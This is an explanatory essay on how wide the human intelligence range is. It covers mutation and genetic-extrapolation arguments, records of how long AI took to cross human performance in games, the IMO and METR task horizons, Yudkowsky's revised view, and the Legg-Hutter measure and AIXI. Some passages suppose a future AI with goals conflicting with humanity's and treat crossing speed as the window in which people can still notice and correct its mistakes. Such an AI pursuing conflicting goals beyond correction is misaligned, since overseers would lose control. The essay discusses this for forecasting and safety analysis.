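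The spread persists because new mutations keep arriving while selection removes old ones. For example, suppose each child has on average one new mutation that slightly impairs thinking, and selection removes 1% of the existing ones in each generation. The average number per person then levels off at 100, where selection removes one mutation for each new one. If chance scatters the mutations independently among people, the standard deviation is the square root of 100, or 10. Somebody three standard deviations below the average carries about 70 of these mutations, and somebody three above it carries about 130. With selection half as strong, the average would be 200 and the standard deviation about 14.

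How far these people differ in intelligence depends on how much harm each mutation does. The calculation doesn't include how hard it would be to design a better brain, so the spread would be the same whether a better design were one simple step away or needed another hundred million years of evolution. Grace's one exception is that the spread would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human.

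This removes the main argument for a narrow range. Defenders of the premise can no longer infer from the similarity of human brains that people perform similarly, or that engineers would need only a short step to cross the range. The range could still be narrow, but they would need to show it with evidence from performance, and those results depend on how performance is measured.

The argument also means that defenders of a wide range can infer little from variation among people about whether the step from mediocre to brilliant will be hard for AI, since mutation could produce that variation in either case. AI Impacts accepts this, but says that knowing the real sources of variation might justify a stronger conclusion. For instance, if people became much cleverer when their brains used more energy, that would suggest that a machine could gain a lot from more computing power. Grace herself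 argues only that mutations might well explain the variation.

### Hsu's extrapolation

Hsu uses human variation to argue that intelligence could go far beyond that of the smartest people who have lived. His account of the genetics resembles Grace's. He thinks that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence and that the less common version of each usually lowers it. No one has the favourable version of all of them, so he asks what would happen if someone did.

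A simple model shows where the large numbers come from. Suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence, everyone has two copies of each, half of all copies are favourable, and every favourable copy adds the same amount. The number of favourable copies a person has is then like the number of heads in 20,000 coin tosses, with an average of 10,000 and a standard deviation of √(20,000 × ½ × ½), or about 71. A person with all 20,000 would be 10,000 / 71, or about 141, standard deviations above the mean. At 15 points per standard deviation, this would be an IQ of more than 2,200.

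Hsu simplifies further by taking the standard deviation to be the square root of the number of variants. This gives a standard deviation of 100 copies and a maximum about 100 standard deviations above average. He puts John von Neumann at about six standard deviations above average. In a popular version of the argument for the magazine Nautilus, he converted the maximum to an IQ of more than 1,000.

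These figures shrink if unfavourable variants are rare, as Hsu believes they are. In his example, the average person has 9,000 favourable variants and 1,000 unfavourable ones, and someone three standard deviations above average has 900 unfavourable ones. If removing 100 unfavourable variants adds three standard deviations, removing all 1,000 adds about 30, not 100. If only 1% of the 20,000 copies in the simple model were unfavourable, the maximum would be 14 standard deviations above average. The figures shrink further because the environment also affects intelligence. If genes account for half of the variation, which is the low end of Hsu's estimate, 141 genetic standard deviations equal only 100 standard deviations of actual ability.

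The number of variants is uncertain too. Hsu estimated it by measuring how the number of genetic differences between people grows with the gap in their intelligence. He found about 40 extra differences per standard deviation, but says random fluctuations in his sample of several thousand people were somewhat larger than this signal. He takes the result as evidence that there aren't many more than 10,000 variants.

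#### Why the effects may stop adding up

All these calculations assume additivity, meaning that each favourable copy raises intelligence by the same amount regardless of a person's other copies. Hsu gives a good reason to expect this to be roughly true of differences among living people. If two unfavourable variants each have a frequency of 1%, only about one person in 10,000 has both, so any interaction between the two contributes little to the differences between people. He also cites dairy farming, where breeders successfully predict milk yield by adding up small genetic effects.

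Geneticists measure the effect of each variant in people who have hundreds or thousands of unfavourable variants elsewhere, and nobody knows what the same variant would do in a person who had every other favourable copy. Each additional favourable copy may add less than the one before, and the last ones may add nothing, because something else may by then limit intelligence.

Such a limit would be hard to detect in data from living people. Suppose the gains rise in a straight line at first but level off at 20 standard deviations. Someone the additive model puts at +3 would be at about +2.8, a difference that is easy to miss, while someone it puts at +141 would be at +20.

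The problem is easier to see with height, for which Hsu found about the same number of genetic differences per standard deviation as for intelligence. If the standard deviation of height is about seven centimetres, his calculation implies that a person with every height-increasing variant would be nearly nine metres tall. At five times normal height and with normal proportions, that person would weigh 125 times as much, but their bones would have only 25 times the cross-sectional area. Long before that point, the variants would stop adding height or the person would be unable to survive. Brains may have similar limits because they need energy and must fit through a birth canal, but nobody knows where those limits are.

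Hsu's best evidence that genetic effects can keep adding up far beyond the original range comes from breeding. After more than 100 generations of selection, the maize strains with the most and the least oil differ by about 32 of the original standard deviations. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, and farm hens nearly one a day. But breeders work in small steps and keep only the plants and animals that thrive, whereas Hsu extrapolates all the way in one calculation. Oil content also has an obvious meaning at any level, because a chemist can measure it.

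An intelligence score 100 standard deviations above average has no established meaning, because no test reaches that far. Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) says Hsu has no idea what an IQ of 1,000 means. Hsu concedes in *Nautilus* that scores in this range may not mean anything, but he is confident that such a person would far exceed anyone who has ever lived.

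His more modest claim is easier to defend. He says that some possible combination of existing genes would put a person as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond a normal human. This needs +12, which is possible even if effects level off at +20 or if only 1% of copies are unfavourable, but gains would still have to continue twice as far as anyone has observed. If they do, the best humans are well short of what even the human design allows, which gives some support to the second premise.

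### Einstein and the mouse

Mutations can explain why people differ, but the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thought they left a larger puzzle unsolved. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), he writes that Yudkowsky's chart had convinced him until he saw Grace's evidence that machines took decades to cross the human range in games such as chess. Even if mutations make some people much less able than others, he asks, isn't the difference between a mouse and an average person still immeasurably greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein?

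One possible explanation for the wide range in chess and mental arithmetic is that people use very little of their brainpower on such tasks. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is extremely slow however fast the computer is. A poor chess player might similarly be running a clumsy imitation of a chess computer on a brain that evolved for other things, while a master has found a way to use more of the brain's power. Alexander doubts this explanation because the range also seemed wide in driving, which uses the vision and coordination that brains did evolve for. His impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst and the best human drivers.

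He also considers whether machines only appear to spend a long time in the human range because they are superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others. He is surprised that the average should fall within the human range so often. One of his readers offered the plausible explanation that people only compare humans with computers on tasks where both have a chance. Nobody compares them at compiling spreadsheets, for example. The same problem affects AI Impacts' examples, since a task becomes a famous test of AI partly because it is neither trivial nor impossible for machines.

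Alexander thinks the data fit best with the idea that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the variation among humans is large by comparison. He invents a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The idiot is still far cleverer than the chimpanzee, but the human range takes up 150 of the 190 points between the mouse and Einstein. Hsu's extrapolation helps him take this seriously, because if changes to existing genes could raise intelligence by 100 standard deviations, evolution might have made a comparable leap between chimpanzees and humans.

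The numbers are invented, and the anatomical evidence Alexander finds for them is slight. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500. The largest and smallest human brains therefore differ by 450 cubic centimetres, and the smallest human brain exceeds a chimpanzee's by at least 550, though Alexander calls the two differences about the same. Brain volume is also a poor guide to how intelligent someone is, if it accounts for only 5 to 15% of the variation in test scores.

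Alexander sees good and bad news in a wide human range. An AI that improved at a steady rate would take a long time to cross it, in science and politics as well as in chess. But if evolution produced such a wide range so quickly, then intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. He notes that AI progress up to 2017 didn't fit this second possibility, because making a better chess engine or self-driving car still took a lot of work.

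## How long AI takes to cross the human range

If the human range is narrow and AI improves at a steady pace, AI should cross that range quickly. Slate Star Codex gives an example in which AI that reaches a mouse's level in 2020 and a chimpanzee's in 2030 might reach an average person's on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January. At a steady pace, this requires the distance from a mouse to a chimpanzee to be about 3,650 times the distance from an average person to Einstein. A wider range would take longer to cross. On Scott Alexander's invented "zoological IQ", an AI that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score of 20 would need another 45 to reach Einstein's 200 at the same pace.

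The crossing time matters because it is the period in which AI is useful but people can still correct it. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the width of the human range as the factor that determines how long people have once AI is economically important. During that time, some people still understand the work better than the AI does, so they can notice its mistakes. Alexander has argued that a slow crossing would probably produce many AIs at about the same level, which people could adjust until they cooperated well. A crossing that took a day or a month would leave no time to notice mistakes or make those adjustments.

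AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* argues that the danger mostly doesn't depend on AI leaping suddenly over the human range, since the fear is that an AI more capable than humanity, with conflicting goals, will exist eventually. A slow crossing can also end with such an AI, but the speed affects how likely people are to find and fix bad goals before then.

### Years between beginner and expert

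For each task, AI Impacts chooses a beginner milestone and an expert milestone, finds the year in which machines passed each, and counts the years between. Its main results are:

| Task | Machines pass beginners | Machines reach the top | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| Draughts | about 1956, 1961 at the latest | 1994 | about 38, at least 33 |
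| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional level only) | about 20 |
| ImageNet image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Most of these dates are approximate. The starting date in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who put a 1957 program at an Elo rating of about 800, apparently without giving a source. Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. AI Impacts therefore uses 2006 as the end date, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the best human 2851. These ratings come from different pools, so comparing them is risky, but an end date of 1997 would still give a crossing time of 40 years.

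*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) compares two versions of AlphaGo with the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. The May 2017 version beat him, and a version from October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half of its own. Progress over the thirty years was uneven. In 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old, and as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1.

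The evidence for the draughts dates is weaker. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* describes its data as somewhat unreliable, and part of its evidence that a 1956 program had reached beginner level is that IBM's share price rose after a demonstration to shareholders. At the top of the human range, Chinook drew six games in 1994 with Marion Tinsley, the best player ever, before illness forced him to withdraw, and it never beat him.

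Korzekwa (2020) claims, based on private conversations with programmers, that a bot could beat a new player of StarCraft, a computer game of fast-moving battles, from the start. In 2018 the program AlphaStar beat a strong professional, but not the best player: the opponent seems to have ranked 13th in that year's championship series. The full crossing therefore took longer than 20 years. The comparison also depends on whether the program is allowed to give commands faster than a human can.

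ImageNet is the outlier, and its human milestones are the least secure. The task is to name what a photograph shows, with five guesses from 1,000 categories. AI Impacts tested five people for *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) and used their median score, 81% correct, as the beginner level. The expert level was the 5.1% error rate of one person who had practised. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts' question, treats the same 5.1% as the *average* human level and half of it as superhuman. Its crossing takes four years, from 2013 to 2017. Both projects' crossing times are far shorter than those for board games, so the choice of milestone doesn't explain the gap between ImageNet and board games.

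The same project gives 18 years for limit poker, from a better-than-average program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. But a program can be better than any human without being unbeatable. The project also reports that Polaris, a program from 2007, beat a group of professionals, which would make the crossing closer to ten years.

### Games and slow hardware

Four of the five tasks in the table are games. Chess players train for years, so much of the difference between a beginner and a champion comes from practice. A reader's comment under *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (Grace, 2015) draws an analogy with language models. Developers first train a model on general text, then may train it further on one subject, such as British history. If it took twenty years of AI progress for a general model without the extra training to match one that had it, the twenty years would measure the value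 of that training, not a difference in general ability. AI Impacts likewise says general intelligence may behave differently because training matters less to it.

Slow early hardware also made chess programs take longer to cross the human range. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that a leading program of 1984 was rated 1631 on a 4 MHz chip, while the program that passed human level in 2005 ran at 1,200 MHz, 300 times the clock speed. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions of one engine and estimates that computing power explains 30 to 50% of computer chess progress. If that share held throughout, hardware supplied about 630 to 1,050 of the 2,100 Elo points between 800 and 2902. A programmer starting with 2006 hardware would have gained those points at once and entered the human range well above its lower end, but would still have had to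 improve the software.

General AI might also gain more from each improvement in hardware than chess programs do. Grace puts the gain for chess programs at 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware. Her rough estimate for doubling a human brain is about 300 points. Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, and its standard deviation is about 10% of the average, so doubling a brain would add about seven standard deviations in size and perhaps two in intelligence. At that rate, gaining 2,100 points would take seven doublings, whereas a chess program would need 35 to 70. Grace calls the correlations problematic. They come from small differences among living people, and the effect of doubling a brain has not been tested.

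Another reason for doubt is that the count covers many programs built over decades, while a single system can improve much faster. AlphaZero and MuZero, programs that learn by playing against themselves, passed the best humans within hours of starting to train. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* does not accept this as evidence of a narrow range, because the first programs to reach a poor human level came decades earlier. But it allows that self-play may better indicate how quickly a future system would cross the range. People had decades to get used to chess programs that were worse than champions, but would have had only hours to inspect AlphaZero while it was at a human level.

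Grace argues that general AI is likely to cross the human range slowly, because many narrow skills that each improve gradually, at different times, probably won't add up to a sudden change. This argument works if general performance is an average of the skills, but it works less well for a job that needs all of them. If a system does each step of a ten-step job correctly 90% of the time, it finishes the whole job without a mistake only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Gradual progress on every step can therefore look sudden to an employer.

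### From silver to full marks

Language models are a newer case, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a good measure of part of their progress. Each year, contestants under 20 attempt six problems for a maximum of 42 points. *2026 IMO Results* (2026) reports that New Zealand's team came 57th of 117 countries with a total of 94, so contestants on a middling team averaged about 16 points. On that team, 16 points earned a bronze medal and 25 earned a silver. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that seven of that year's 666 contestants scored full marks.

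| Year | AI developer | Result | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google | four of six problems, silver standard | not the official AI grading, which began in 2025 |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | 35 of 42, gold standard | the organisers, who confirmed it |
| 2025 | OpenAI | 35 of 42, gold standard | former medallists |
| 2026 | Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 42 of 42 each | the organisers, by press and company accounts |
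| 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 of 42 each | AI agents in an investor's private test |

Google's 2024 system took two to three days, and people had to translate the problems for it first. Willison notes that the 2025 model needed no translation and finished within the contestants' time limit. He also quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the 2025 entrants were the first group of AI systems to be officially graded. Dawn reports that Google cited the IMO president's confirmation of its score, but Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores* described OpenAI's score as still awaiting the IMO's confirmation.

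The 2026 results also differ in how reliably they were graded. Xiaohongshu, the company behind the app RedNote, said it submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading, and Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that only Xiaohongshu's and Huawei's results went through the official process. The investor Deedy Das tested the other four models himself and used agents built on Claude, Anthropic's own model, to grade their solutions.

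If a typical contestant scores about 16, AI covered a little over half the distance from that score to the maximum of 42 between 2024 and 2026. This comparison is rough because the problems change every year. It also covers only the top of the human range, since even the weakest contestants are far better at mathematics than most adults. Because scores stop at 42, they can't measure how far machines have gone past the best contestants.

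Progress was slower in detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness and that doctors diagnose from photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares both machines and individual experts with the pooled opinion of several experts. Automated systems started just below expert level but took around ten years to reach it. Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* describes a 2016 paper in which a Google algorithm was as accurate as ophthalmologists.

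AI matched experts in one study, but the products that clinics can buy vary widely. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. The most sensitive algorithm caught about 86% of the cases, and the least sensitive caught 51%. Most did no better than human graders. A high score in one place may not carry over to another because clinics differ in their cameras and patients, whereas everyone at the Olympiad gets the same six problems.

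### Task length

METR's time horizon covers computer work over a longer period. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, a sixtyfold increase in 29 months. The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but about every 89 days from 2024 onwards. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gave a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

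In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it said its June 2026 estimates for the model GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. The best models have reached the limit of what these tasks can measure, so the time horizon can no longer show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

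A time horizon also doesn't measure where a model falls between a dull person and a genius. A competent programmer and a brilliant one can both finish a 16-hour task, though perhaps not in the same number of hours. The length of a task doesn't determine how much ability it requires, since some long tasks need only patience and some short ones can be done only by a genius.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

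In 2025 a user on X wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart with a tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but said he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on this subject. He also put the time in question at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He wrote that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

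His reply led to a long discussion on an online forum. The person who started it had long considered the chart Yudkowsky's most obvious mistake about AI, and wanted to know why he had made it. A confused commenter replied that, as they understood it, the 2008 post said that the differences in intelligence we are familiar with tell us little about how large such differences can be in principle, and that recent progress in AI had no bearing on this claim. The original poster accepted the correction and apologised for being sloppy.

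Yudkowsky then wrote that there was nothing to take back. He said he had indeed meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". He had not thought that either person in the exchange was talking about how vast the space above that range is.

Yudkowsky gave up his claim that AI would cross the human range quickly, but he kept his claim that there is much room above it. His concession weakens his chart as a guide to forecasting. A reader who took the short distance between the village idiot and Einstein on the chart to mean a short time would have been wrong, as Yudkowsky says he was.

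### Competing explanations

One explanation for the slow crossing is that language models learn by imitating human text. Developers can easily collect ordinary people's writing from the internet, and training on it takes a model from nothing to something like human level within months. Enough examples of brilliant thinking are much harder to collect, so further progress depends on new research by people. A participant in the discussion who favoured this view thought Yudkowsky held roughly the same one. If it is right, progress should slow once models reach the level of their data. A different kind of AI that could keep improving through the same training process, without human examples, might still cross the range very quickly, so the years that language models took would be weak evidence of how long that system would take.

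Another participant objected that the slowdown isn't visible. METR's horizon grew at least as fast after developers stopped relying mainly on larger amounts of text as it had before. The defender of the imitation view replied that later progress should be compared with the enormous rise within a single training run, and that it is slow by that standard. That may be true, but it makes the explanation harder to test, since almost any rate of progress would be slow next to a model's first few months of training.

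Another explanation is that models make up for weak reasoning with broad knowledge. They have learned so many facts and ways of solving problems that they can compete with people, even though they need far more examples to learn anything new. Extra knowledge raises performance more slowly than extra intelligence would, so models move through the human range gradually, even if only a small difference in the brain separates a dull person from a genius. If this is right, models should do worst where stored knowledge helps least, and a breakthrough in learning efficiency could cause a sudden jump in performance.

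The main evidence that machines learn less efficiently than people is that a person improves much more than a machine from a thousand games of chess or Go. But machines can easily play huge numbers of practice games, so researchers have had little reason to make them learn from fewer. One commenter pointed out that game-playing networks are perhaps 100 times smaller than language models, which are themselves perhaps 10 to 100 times smaller than human brains, and that larger networks learn more from the same data. The inefficiency might therefore shrink as models grow, without any breakthrough. The commenter also doubted that intelligence and knowledge are separate.

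Progress may also have been smooth throughout, with nothing special about human level. Performance would then rise by about the same amount each time developers multiply their computing power by a given factor, so gains would be steady while computing power grows exponentially and slower if that growth stops. For example, going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires about seven doublings of the time horizon. That would take about 20 months at one doubling every 89 days, or nearly four years at one every 196 days.

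AI can progress smoothly and still have a long way to go. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, because AI is moving fast but intelligence is broader than people appreciate. On this view, models would keep improving at tests while still falling short of people at work that needs creativity, insight and broad competence. Some participants in the 2025 discussion also doubted that models could yet fully replace even the worst members of many professions, although the models might be better at most of the separate tasks. If they were right, AI had not yet fully entered the human range in those jobs, and it was too early to measure how long AI takes to cross that range.

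Some people think that a few years is still fast. One commenter pointed out that the best language models barely reasoned until December 2024, yet two systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad about eight months later. The commenter thought the chart would have held up very well if models reached Einstein's level within another couple of years. This view predicts a date, so it can be proved wrong, but it is much weaker than the original claim. In his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had defined a fast increase in capability as one that took "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Alexander's example was an AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by 1 February. Five years is a small part of AI's history, but it is sixty times as long as Alexander's month, and developers can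 release, test and correct several generations of models in that time.

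## What an optimal agent is

The second premise, that an optimal agent would be far above the human range, needs a measure that covers far more than one game, and an agent that scores highest on it. Hutter and Shane Legg, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, provide both.

### Scoring an agent across environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this precise, they describe a loop in which the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose each action, based on everything that has happened so far. Under this definition, two agents with the same policy are equally intelligent, even if they work differently inside.

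In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The agent wins both coins if it guesses correctly. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head wins half the rounds, and no policy does better. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up 81% of the time, and an agent that keeps count of the results will soon switch to guessing two.

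The value *V* of a policy in an environment is the total reward that an agent with that policy can expect there. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward can never exceed 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is marked correct, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth.

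Their measure of simplicity is *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. A trillion zeros in a row have a low *K*, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits have a high one, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will print them. The Legg-Hutter score of a policy π is its value in every environment μ, weighted and added up:

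Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Each extra bit of program length halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

The score measures good judgement on average, and luck in a single case hardly affects it. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, so a sensible player says "Yes" to the thirteenth, but the questioner shoots anybody who does. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. The sensible player still scores higher overall, because environments in which a pattern simply continues have shorter programs than those in which it breaks at the thirteenth step.

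Legg and Hutter use the score to rank some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom, and the chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude learner that records which actions have brought rewards scores higher than Deep Blue. A learner that also remembers its previous action does better still, and one that plans two steps ahead does better than that. The scale has a known maximum, but Legg and Hutter couldn't place humans on it because they had no experimental results. People would do well in very simple environments, but the brain is specialised for information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether a person would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms.

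### AIXI step by step

The agent at the top of the scale is AIXI. At each moment it does the following:

1. It takes every program that could be its environment and discards those that contradict what it has experienced so far.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length), so that each additional bit makes a program half as likely.
3. It considers every possible plan, including how to respond to each thing that might happen, and works out the expected total reward of each plan over the whole weighted mixture of programs.
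4. It takes the first action of the best plan.
5. It receives an observation and a reward, and returns to the first step.

AIXI learns by discarding programs that don't fit its observations. Suppose two programs fit everything it has observed so far. In the first, which is 3 bits long, pressing the left button always gives a reward, while in the second, which is 8 bits long, the rewards stop after the third press. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/256, so AIXI treats the first as 32 times as likely and presses left. If the fourth press gives no reward, AIXI discards the first program and plans with the second.

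AIXI explores without being told to. Suppose the left button is certain to give a reward of 0.5 per press. Of two equally long programs, one predicts that the right button always gives 1, and the other predicts that it always gives 0. With one press remaining, both buttons have an expected reward of 0.5. With ten presses remaining, always pressing left gives a total of 5. Trying the right button first gives a total of 10 if its reward is 1, and 4.5 if its reward is 0 and the agent then switches to the left one, for an average of 7.25. AIXI would therefore try the right button, and it would stop experimenting once it had nothing useful to learn.

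AIXI scores highest on the Legg-Hutter scale because it maximises what the scale measures. Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that, whatever weights the environments are given, an agent that plans with those same weights scores highest. AIXI therefore defines perfection relative to a measure, and it can be informative about levels of intelligence above the human one only as far as the measure is.

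### DeepMind's three levels

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to name levels on a scale. The paper, whose coauthors include Legg and Hutter, came out of Google DeepMind in June 2026 and has since been revised. The lowest level is AGI, which the paper places at about the median human. It defines ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that interest people. The highest level is universal AI, which is AIXI or any other agent with the maximum Legg-Hutter score.

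They also give a concrete bar for ASI. It should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it should do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 years of human work within a year. The technology is limited to that of 2010 because the experts could otherwise spend their ten years building an ASI, have it solve the problem, and so match any machine.

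This bar has the advantage of being easy to picture, but Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the Legg-Hutter score literally. They assign no score to the median human or to the 30,000 experts, so the three levels are ranked, but the distances between them are unspecified. Unlike Yudkowsky's chart, this scale has an exact definition for its last level.

### No computer can run AIXI

*K* cannot be computed in general, because finding it for an environment would require running every shorter program to see whether it produces the same environment. Some programs run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. Even with such a method, working through every plan against every program would take an impossible amount of computation. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the score can only be approached by ever longer computation,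 which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

In principle, programs that a computer can run can still come as close to AIXI's score as one likes, as Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Their proof uses a table that lists what AIXI would do in each situation during its first steps. If each step's reward counts for 5% less than the one before, the first 90 steps account for 99% of the total weight, and an agent that copies AIXI for those steps scores within 0.01 of it. But even if the environment can send only two different signals at each step, the table needs about 10^27 entries, and nobody has a way to find out what they are.

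AIXI is also defined as separate from the world it acts in. It considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI itself or another agent of the same kind. It could not represent the possibility that a fire will destroy the machine it runs on. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that deals with this problem. A real AI would be a physical object that opponents can reach, so an argument about conflict needs an ideal agent that can take this into account.

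### Best on average

AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent 1 earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent 2 earns 0.2 and 0.9. If the shortest program for the first environment is 2 bits long and the shortest for the second is 5, the weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent 1 scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/32, or 0.228, and agent 2 scores 0.078. Agent 1 is much more intelligent by this measure, but anyone who has to act in the second environment should still prefer agent 2.

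In practice people have to act in one environment, and agents with a head start there can beat AIXI. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of Google's self-driving car system, which would do worse than AIXI at most things unrelated to driving, but riding with AIXI while it learned to drive would be dangerous. Genewein and colleagues answer that a fair comparison gives AIXI the same training data as its rival. They accept that a specialised system may still do better on a particular set of tests, and that AIXI is certain to win only as the tests become broader.

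Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, even one that always presses the same button. For any policy, some environment gives reward forever to an agent that takes the policy's next action and gives nothing to an agent that acts differently, so an agent that does better elsewhere will do worse there.

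One could instead require an agent to do as well as possible in every environment once it has had time to learn. AIXI fails this test too, because it may stop exploring too early. An agent called BayesExp passes a weak version of the test by exploring more, but it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. An agent can even pass by falling into a trap, because doing as well as possible is easy in a place with no way out and almost no rewards.

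### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one command in one language may take a page in another. Legg and Hutter's score therefore needs a reference language, which they specify as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

The choice of language hardly matters for many purposes. An interpreter lets one language run programs from another, so changing the language changes every *K* by at most the length of an interpreter. An extra thousand bits make little difference to a program of a billion bits. But the weights are powers of two, so even a few bits can change them a lot. In the example of the two agents, suppose that in another language the first environment takes 5 bits and the second takes 2. Each length has changed by only 3 bits, but the weights have swapped, so agent 2 now scores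 0.231 and agent 1 scores 0.053.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of agents could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference language was simple. Leike and Hutter later showed how large the effect can be when the language is badly chosen. They constructed a language that gives great weight to a world in which any departure from a fixed policy leads to "hell", a state with no further rewards. An AIXI agent using this language follows the fixed policy, however foolish, unless that policy's expected reward is close to zero.

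In one version, AIXI gives the hell world, where disobeying the fixed policy earns nothing, a probability of 99%, and all other worlds together 1%. Disobeying earns at most 1 in those other worlds, so its expected reward is at most 0.01. If the expected reward for obeying is more than 0.01, AIXI obeys. It never discovers its mistake, because obeying has the same results whether or not the hell world is real. If the task is to predict a series of zeros and ones, and the fixed policy is right only a third of the time, AIXI will be right a third of the time forever, while flipping a coin would be right about half the time.

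A system that only makes predictions doesn't have this problem. It observes the next digit whatever it predicted, so a bad choice of language causes a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent observes only the results of its own actions, so a bad starting assumption can keep it from the evidence that would correct that assumption.

AIXI built with one language can therefore score close to the minimum when measured with another. And for any policy that a computer can run, even doing nothing, some language gives it a score very close to the maximum. The choice of language can affect both which of two agents scores higher and by how much. Leike and Hutter describe a language that puts almost all the weight on a single world, where the first action leads either to full rewards forever or to none. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, so two agents that differ only in that action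 can be at opposite ends of the scale.

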